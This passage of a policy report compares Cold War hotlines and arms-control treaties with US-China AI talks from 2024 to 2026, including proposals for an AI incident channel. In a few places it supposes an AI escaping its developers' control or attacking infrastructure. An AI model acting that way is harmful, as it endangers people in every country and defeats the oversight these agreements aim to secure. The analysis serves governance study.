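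The Chinese case shows that these features are not enough if a government does not want to answer. Blaming a failed call on a lack of political will explains little unless we can recognise that lack beforehand. Two signs to check are whether both sides expect to suffer from the same accidents and whether either government has used silence as a punishment before. On both counts, the United States and the Soviet Union had better prospects in 1972 than the United States and China had in 2001.

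The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that making agreements at a higher level of government might also help. The 1972 agreement bound the two governments, while the arrangements with China are between defence ministries, and China's leaders have ordered their ministry to break off contact. An agreement signed by both presidents might be harder to suspend, though calls on the line between the two countries' leaders went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

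### Proposals for AI

*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would cover drones and other military systems that can act without a human operator. If such a drone fired on a ship, the ship's government might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Countries could agree, for example, that their drones would never fire first or would stay out of certain disputed areas. Each side could watch how the other's drones behaved, even though it couldn't inspect their software.

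Horowitz and Scharre also gave an example of how such rules can fail. Traditional naval law regulated attacks on merchant ships, but in the First World War submarines could obey it only by surfacing, which left them open to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that made drones easy to destroy might not last long in a war either.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Shoker and colleagues list the participants' proposals, which included crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, publishing what models can do and testing them jointly. A hotline could help a government find out whether a person or a machine had caused an attack, or whether a video of a foreign leader was genuine. In March 2022, for instance, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender.

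The participants could not settle what would count as an AI incident, why anyone would report one, or how others could check a report's accuracy. The two navies had an easier task, because a near-collision at sea has witnesses on both sides. If an AI system misbehaves inside a company's data centre, a foreign government may find out only if someone tells it. Private companies also have much of the expertise, so even if two governments had a working hotline, the people using it might not understand the problem.

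In 2026, after China announced that it would start a dialogue on AI with the United States, Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, proposed an AI incident channel between the two governments to address some of these problems. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers lives or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Under one version of their plan, the American State Department and China's foreign ministry would run the channel with help from technical agencies. They prefer civilian agencies because governments are more likely to cut military contacts in a dispute. Officials would use the channel routinely so that it worked in an emergency, whereas the existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

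This plan provides for shared definitions, working-level contacts and regular use, but it can't guarantee that anyone will answer. To make a reply more likely, Karson and Koh would limit the channel to dangers both countries face, such as loss of control or the theft of a model by criminals, and exclude attacks by either government. China might still object that a channel with no limits on development makes an American lead safer and more acceptable. But China has less to gain from leaving AI accidents dangerous than from leaving naval encounters dangerous, because an out-of-control American system could harm China too. Fear of blame may be a bigger obstacle, since the country that sends the first warning may have to admit that it caused the problem.

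### False assurance

Communication can also make a government feel safer than it is. In 1962 Soviet officials assured Kennedy that they were not putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and he learned the truth from aerial photographs. Miller points out that a dishonest government could also use a hotline to deceive. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message in 1967, a vague appeal for peace, was partly meant to gain time for the Arab armies. Lying about AI may be even easier because, as a Lawfare article argues, the technology leaves little evidence of how a government plans to use it.

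A lie does the most damage when the other side gives something up because of it. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre warn that a country could leave itself vulnerable if it cut back on military AI, trusting others to follow a code of conduct. A hotline or an incident channel requires no such cuts, so each government can keep its defences and keep collecting intelligence.

Governments can also reduce the danger by sending information that the other side can check. On 6 June 1967 Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American planes of taking part in the war, and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Kosygin did not have to trust Johnson, because the Soviet government could ask its own ships in the Mediterranean. They found no sign of American involvement, and the accusations disappeared from the Soviet press. A warning about a stolen AI model could work similarly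 if it included technical details that the other country's experts could look for on their own networks. They would have no way to check a promise that a secret project had stopped.

A false alarm is also possible. Horowitz and Scharre note that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands can be as dangerous as no signal, which is a reason to practise with ordinary messages before an emergency, as the two navies did.

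Leaders might also treat a hotline as a substitute for dealing with the weapons. Schelling complained in 1984 that the US-Soviet hotline had led to few further measures for calming crises. But Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement a first step and hoped broader agreements would follow. Treaties limiting weapons did follow, so the hotline at least did not prevent them.

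## Cold War agreements that limited weapons

Between 1946 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear tests, missiles, missile defences and biological weapons. The main agreements varied widely in how well they held.

| Agreement | How the parties could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international agency with inspectors | The Soviet Union refused it |
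| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Signs of explosions detectable from abroad | Still in force, but testing moved underground |
| Limits on missile launchers, 1972 | Satellites | Launcher numbers held, but warheads multiplied |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | The Soviet Union corrected a violation; the United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
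| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors and satellites | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty collapsed in 2019 |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than ten. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international agency should control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards. The committee did not think ordinary inspections would be enough. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

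President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch began on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, then work out the controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. The LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch plan* calls what the Soviet Union would have received in return a "pinky promise". Under the Soviet order, the United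 States would have destroyed its bombs before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949 made the plan pointless.

The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The order of the steps was at least as serious a problem, and would have arisen even if both governments had been willing to accept an international agency. But a better order might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb and may never have meant to stop it.

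The episode is also the closest historical test of Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should win the AI race first and then offer China terms. By 1946 the United States had won the race to build an atomic bomb, and it offered the Soviet Union terms, but the Soviet Union preferred to catch up. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few bombs gave the United States much less power than superintelligence would.

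### The test ban

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as spying. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from outside. It allowed underground tests because the three governments could not agree on a way to check for them. Radioactive fallout fell sharply. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so it did little to slow the development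 of weapons. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

### The missile agreements of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles inside, so the two governments agreed to limit launchers instead. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and set up a standing commission to discuss suspected violations in private.

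Neither side significantly violated the launcher limits, but both got around them by fitting missiles with several warheads each. This let them add thousands of warheads during the 1970s without more launchers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day, limited defences against missiles to two sites in each country, and later to one. Limiting defences removed a reason to build more missiles. A side with good defences might hope to strike first and shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left, so the enemy would build more to be safe.

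Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Nixon's government used this treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and its own advantage at the same time. The launcher limits suited the Americans, who had stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union was still building them. Giving up missile defences was also a fairly small sacrifice, since they did not work very well. The United States closed its only defence site in 1976, although the treaty allowed it to keep one. The two governments might therefore have shown much of the same restraint without an agreement.

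Better evidence that the treaty affected conduct comes from a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In 1983, American satellites spotted it in a place the treaty did not allow. After years of complaints, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. By then Gorbachev wanted better relations, so the treaty was probably not the only reason.

### A ban that nobody could check

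The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. The convention has no inspections, and a laboratory that grows germs for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme in secret, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

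Ken Alibek, a leading official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly making such weapons too. The ban had no inspections, so it could not correct that belief, and it gave American officials little help in finding out that they were being deceived.

The United States appears to have kept its word, even though it too could have hidden a programme. However, it had decided before the convention that it did not need biological weapons. It also did not later press for strict inspections. In the 1990s it passed up the chance to have inspectors regularly visit Russian laboratories, mainly because they would also have visited its own biodefence laboratories.

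### The missiles that both sides destroyed

The Soviet SS-20 and American Pershing II missiles could hit targets in Europe and the western Soviet Union within minutes. Their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count the missiles, and an agreement to limit them would need inspectors.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that the proposal would have let Soviet inspectors see American stealth technology and radar. Some called the proposal "Fruit Loops", because inspectors could have demanded to see even a breakfast cereal factory.

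The second round of negotiations, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. Each side could station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's container. This let inspectors tell the two missiles apart without learning how the SS-25 worked. The Soviet side still worried about the scanner, and later complained that its pictures were a few centimetres larger than agreed.

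By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the launcher limits of 1972, because both governments gave up modern, working weapons.

The factory inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a new cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit. The United States withdrew in 2019.

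The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that this kind of delay is typical (NIPP, 2026). It believes that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that Washington keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal fit that description, but the Krasnoyarsk radar fits it less well because patient complaints got a result.

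### No limits since February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

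Little came of it. In August, Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026, in Russian) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said there was no dialogue on the subject. In September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

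On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three leaders did not set a date for it or commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The leaders also repeated that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same statement in 1985, and a treaty followed two years later.

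### Why states refuse inspections

Countries could save a great deal of money by limiting weapons together, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they want. The paper asks why states so often refuse to allow this.

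Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who visits a base to check for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough that states don't gain by cheating, but that don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement.

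To illustrate the first condition, suppose a secret weapons programme reduces a state's payoff by 1 point a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year. Success is worth 30 points more than keeping the agreement, and being caught before then reduces the payoff by 10. If inspectors catch an unsuccessful cheater with probability *τ*, the expected gain from a year of cheating is −1 + 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10*τ*, or 2 − 9*τ*. The state gains nothing on average by cheating if *τ* is at least 2/9, about 22 percent. If success is worth 90 points instead of 30, *τ* has to be at least 8/9, about 89 percent.

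Suppose that any inspections able to catch more than 60 percent of violations would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The countries could then agree to limit the weaker weapon with any detection rate between 22 and 60 percent. They could not agree to limit the more powerful one, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race. If satellites and spies can catch 22 percent of violations, the countries can limit the weaker weapon without inspectors.

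Aschenbrenner's fear of a small secret programme concerns the first condition. Coe and Vaynman agree that inspections must be closer when a country could gain more by cheating, and that a limit of zero weapons is harder to check than a limit of a hundred. But in their model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would be possible no matter how much a cheater could gain. An agreement on AI may therefore depend as much on what else inspectors would see as on how powerful the technology is.

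### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, limits that would have required inspections because factories and pilots could switch quickly from civilian to military work. British officials opposed inspections for fear of exposing what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans did not want Japan to find out how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

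Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it protected most were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded him. He had reason to worry, since the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between proving he had disarmed and protecting himself, there would have been no war in 2003. This is a bold claim, because the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

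The Cold War cases are more convincing because similar negotiations had different results. The freeze proposed in 1964 failed, but the launcher limits of 1972 succeeded after satellites improved. The first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles failed, but the second succeeded after the negotiators designed less intrusive inspections.

However, Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds, so technology was not the only change. His government decided that the generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that foreign inspectors would do little harm to Soviet security. Officials who cite military secrets may therefore have other motives, and outsiders cannot easily tell how severe the trade-off between inspections and security is. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that a new leader or social unrest creates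 uncertainty that can make rivals willing to sign an agreement, and that rivals who expect deception then take a calculated risk on one with intensive inspections.

The theory also helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Outsiders could not reliably detect a secret programme, and neither superpower wanted them in its laboratories. Coe and Vaynman would expect no working agreement under those conditions, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from building biological weapons.

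### What is different about AI

AI software cannot be counted the way missiles can, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Chips and large data centres are easier to count, so an agreement would probably limit those, just as the 1972 agreement limited launchers because satellites could see them. It would have the same weakness, because developers that could not add chips would try harder to improve their algorithms, much as governments added warheads when they could not add launchers.

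*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies that have both civilian and military uses. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, it argues that control is most likely to work if inspectors can easily tell military uses from civilian ones and if the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition well. A superintelligence project might meet them better if governments kept its data centres separate from those running military AI, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. But a company might build superintelligence as the next version of a commercial product, in the same data centres that serve its customers.

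Governments could avoid this problem with a broader ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles between the wars would have been easy to check, because inspectors would not have needed to tell lorries from military vehicles. It would also have been ruinously expensive. A ban on all very large data centres would be easier to check than a ban on certain uses of them, but it would stop much useful work.

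The number of parties does not yet prevent an agreement on AI. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can afford to train the most capable models. The test ban began with three nuclear powers and survived without France and China. But the treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that a country outside an agreement can become a reason for members to leave it. As AI gets cheaper to develop, more countries could become such a reason.

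Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian companies to reveal fewer military secrets than inspections of bases, which is one advantage of private ownership. Inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But AI companies have valuable secrets of their own, and some work for the military. An inspector who gained access to an AI model might also be able to copy it, whereas an inspector in a missile factory could only learn how a missile worked.

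Copying also makes disarmament hard to prove. Soviet inspectors could watch the Americans destroy a Pershing II and know it was gone, but a developer could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere. Limits on building such models are therefore more promising than agreements to destroy them afterwards.

AI changes much faster than Cold War weapons did. The test ban took five years to negotiate, and the launcher limits took two and a half. Leading developers now release several models in that time, so a treaty that described particular systems would be out of date before anyone signed it. The commission set up in 1972 offers a partial solution, because it let officials adapt the technical rules without negotiating a new treaty each time. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could also help to monitor arms control.

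### When the technology itself is the danger

A nuclear weapon in storage is dangerous mainly because of what its owner or a thief might do with it, but an AI that escaped its developers' control could harm everyone, including the country that built it. This is the most hopeful difference between the two technologies. If both governments believe AI poses this danger, a cheater has less to gain, and in Coe and Vaynman's model less thorough inspections would then be enough.

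*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical plans for international control can win broad support. The 1946 Baruch Plan for control of atomic energy had such support and still failed, even though the danger was already clear. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities, whereas a future technology may do no visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

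The test ban may be the closest precedent, because fallout also harmed the people of the country that was testing. Both superpowers gave up the most harmful kind of test, and they could do so without trusting each other because cheating would have been easy to detect. They could also keep testing underground. AI developers might accept a ban on one especially dangerous practice if they could still make progress in a safer way, but a complete ban on building superintelligence would leave them no such alternative.

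### Lessons that still apply

The order of steps matters as much for an AI agreement as it did for the Baruch Plan in 1946. If China had to open its data centres while the United States kept its lead and promised to slow down later, China would have the same objection the Soviet Union had then. Both countries would need to give something up at each stage, and each stage would have to be small enough that neither country would be ruined if the other stopped there.

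The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory is a useful model for inspections because it let inspectors check one thing and revealed little else. Verifying limits on AI requires a similar method, such as a way to show how much computing power was used to build a model without exposing the model. Engineers can work on that before governments are ready to negotiate. The research behind the factory inspections began in late 1983, just after the first round of talks broke down, and the equipment was available when the politics changed.

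Even a good agreement may not last. The 1987 treaty kept a class of missiles out of both arsenals for about two decades and then collapsed, and New START ended with nothing to replace it. Those years were still valuable, because a country rebuilds its missiles slowly enough for its rival to respond. A country that left an AI agreement might catch up much faster if it had kept its chips and researchers, which would give the others little warning.

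## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and resumed them in 2026, more than two years later. By early December 2026 they had declared that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI risks, and agreed to set up an incident channel, but none of these steps limits the AI that either country may build.

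### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator among the bodies that supported the Chinese side.

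The Americans came to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI and complained about misuse of the technology, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The United States had limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

According to Geopolitechs, the Americans treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as talks on climate had been. With that aim, China had good reason to raise its largest grievance. It also had to consider that if an agreement on risk made both countries more cautious while the chip controls stayed in place, the United States would keep its lead. American officials regarded the controls as a matter of national security and were not offering to trade them for a safety agreement.

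### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement.

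The promise appeared in a summary of the meeting, so it has no legal force. The two leaders also did not define human control. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack, and an officer has three minutes to approve it. A person would make the decision, but would have little chance to check whether the system was right. The promise also leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning, intelligence and choosing targets, and neither can check what the other has installed in its command centres.

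The United States had already committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official said that Britain and France had done the same, and urged China and Russia to follow. The Lima statement therefore added China's agreement. There is no public sign that either country had planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the statement probably ruled out something that neither wanted to do. If believed, it could still reassure a government that feared the other's missiles might launch automatically.

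According to the newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima statement, and the United States and China to add more detailed methods for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks the two countries need to agree on specific red lines. Specific red lines would be more useful than repeating the general promise, but they would be no easier to check inside secret command systems.

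### More than two years without talks

The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and did not continue the talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving frontier AI became more common.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes distrust and competition as the main obstacles, but it also partly blames weak institutions. American agencies lose many of their leaders when a new president takes office. Without agencies that can evaluate models, define which incidents are serious and authorise the next step, it argues, support from the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process".

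The collapse of the Geneva talks fits this explanation, since the officials who ran them left with Biden. But the new administration also described AI as a race to win, and it might have dropped the talks even if a permanent office had run them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived the change from Carter to Reagan partly because naval officers ran it. AI has no comparable group of officials in both capitals who deal with the same accidents every year.

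### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, both governments had become more worried about AI accidents and misuse. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attribute the US government's growing concern largely to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which Anthropic released only to a limited group. The administration then issued an executive order strengthening its oversight of frontier models. In China, Xi had spoken of "technological loss of control", and the 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

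Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. He gave no agenda, but Bessent said that the two countries would discuss a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks.

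The two governments could agree more easily to keep such models from terrorists than to restrain themselves, because neither would fall behind the other by doing so. They could still disagree about how to do it. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a protocol that restricted this would affect them more than their American rivals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the scholars in the newsletter, warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also said that China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone.

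Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the Beijing summit overall produced few major new deals, and predicted that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. The AI talks also took about 18 weeks to start, longer than Bessent had suggested. In July, reports still described the dates of the planned September meeting as unsettled.

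Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators distrusted the American motive for talks. They thought the Trump administration wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on China's AI development, which it did in November.

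### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI as well as trade when they met in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade mechanism during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

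Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI and a Chinese one.

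| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one | The same |

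The two texts agree on the substance. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference between "by" in the American text and "in" in the Chinese text could matter more, since a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

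Neither text defines an incident or requires either government to report one. The Chinese list also includes a commitment by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This is a separate commitment, but it could matter for AI because a military accident might involve an autonomous weapon.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the talks produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president with that view can accept an incident channel more readily than a limit on development, because the channel does not slow anyone down.

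Chinese officials appear to have wanted more detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. That person said time had been short in September and the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November.

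Yuyuan Tantian suggests that the United States and China begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The commentary also calls for more countries to take part in discussions of AI. This is a well-connected commentator's account of the Chinese position, and the United States had not accepted it as an agenda.

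### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. In the same speech, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, he said the two governments were still setting up the direct warning channel.

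A week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

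The agreement Bessent described goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he first spoke of involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of involving them in "major" actions and operations. The first description would rule out a defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The second would allow it, and might also allow a drone to choose its own targets within an operation that a general had approved. The two governments would have to settle which they meant before anyone could say that either had broken the agreement.

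The Chinese account was vaguer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. Bessent is therefore the main source for the more detailed military agreement.

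Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's own account, they did not discuss what "minimum" meant. An agreement without a definition cannot guide a company's engineers or an army's weapons designers. The remark shows only that Trump was willing to speak favourably of guardrails, two months after saying he was reluctant to add any.

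Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards among many countries. A two-country agreement is therefore more likely than a global one, at least while Trump is president, but many in China want more countries involved. Cai argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers, and Sun would bring the understanding on nuclear weapons to the United Nations.

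It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month in a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry confirmed officials met by video. Nothing as definite is public about a November session on AI or a first message on the incident channel.

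### How an incident channel would work

The most detailed public plans come from IAPS researchers. Besides the scope and hosts that Karson and Koh proposed for the channel, they specify that it should carry only factual, technical information, not accusations, intelligence or arguments about AI policy. Officials would take part voluntarily, and the two governments would renew the arrangement periodically.

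The trigger would be an urgent incident, such as a compromised AI attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. Karson and Koh exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, because these need repair more than an emergency warning.

IAPS's *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends a standard written template for notifications. A useful template might have fields for the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, the networks it reached, whether it was still active and how to stop it. Officials could translate the headings in advance to save time in an emergency.

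The recipients of a warning would need technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre built for exchanging notices with Moscow. Karson and Koh suggest that the department get support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that has agreements with the leading American developers to test their models before release. In China, they suggest the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. It could also lead in place of the foreign ministry, so that a warning would reach experts without first going through the political hierarchy.

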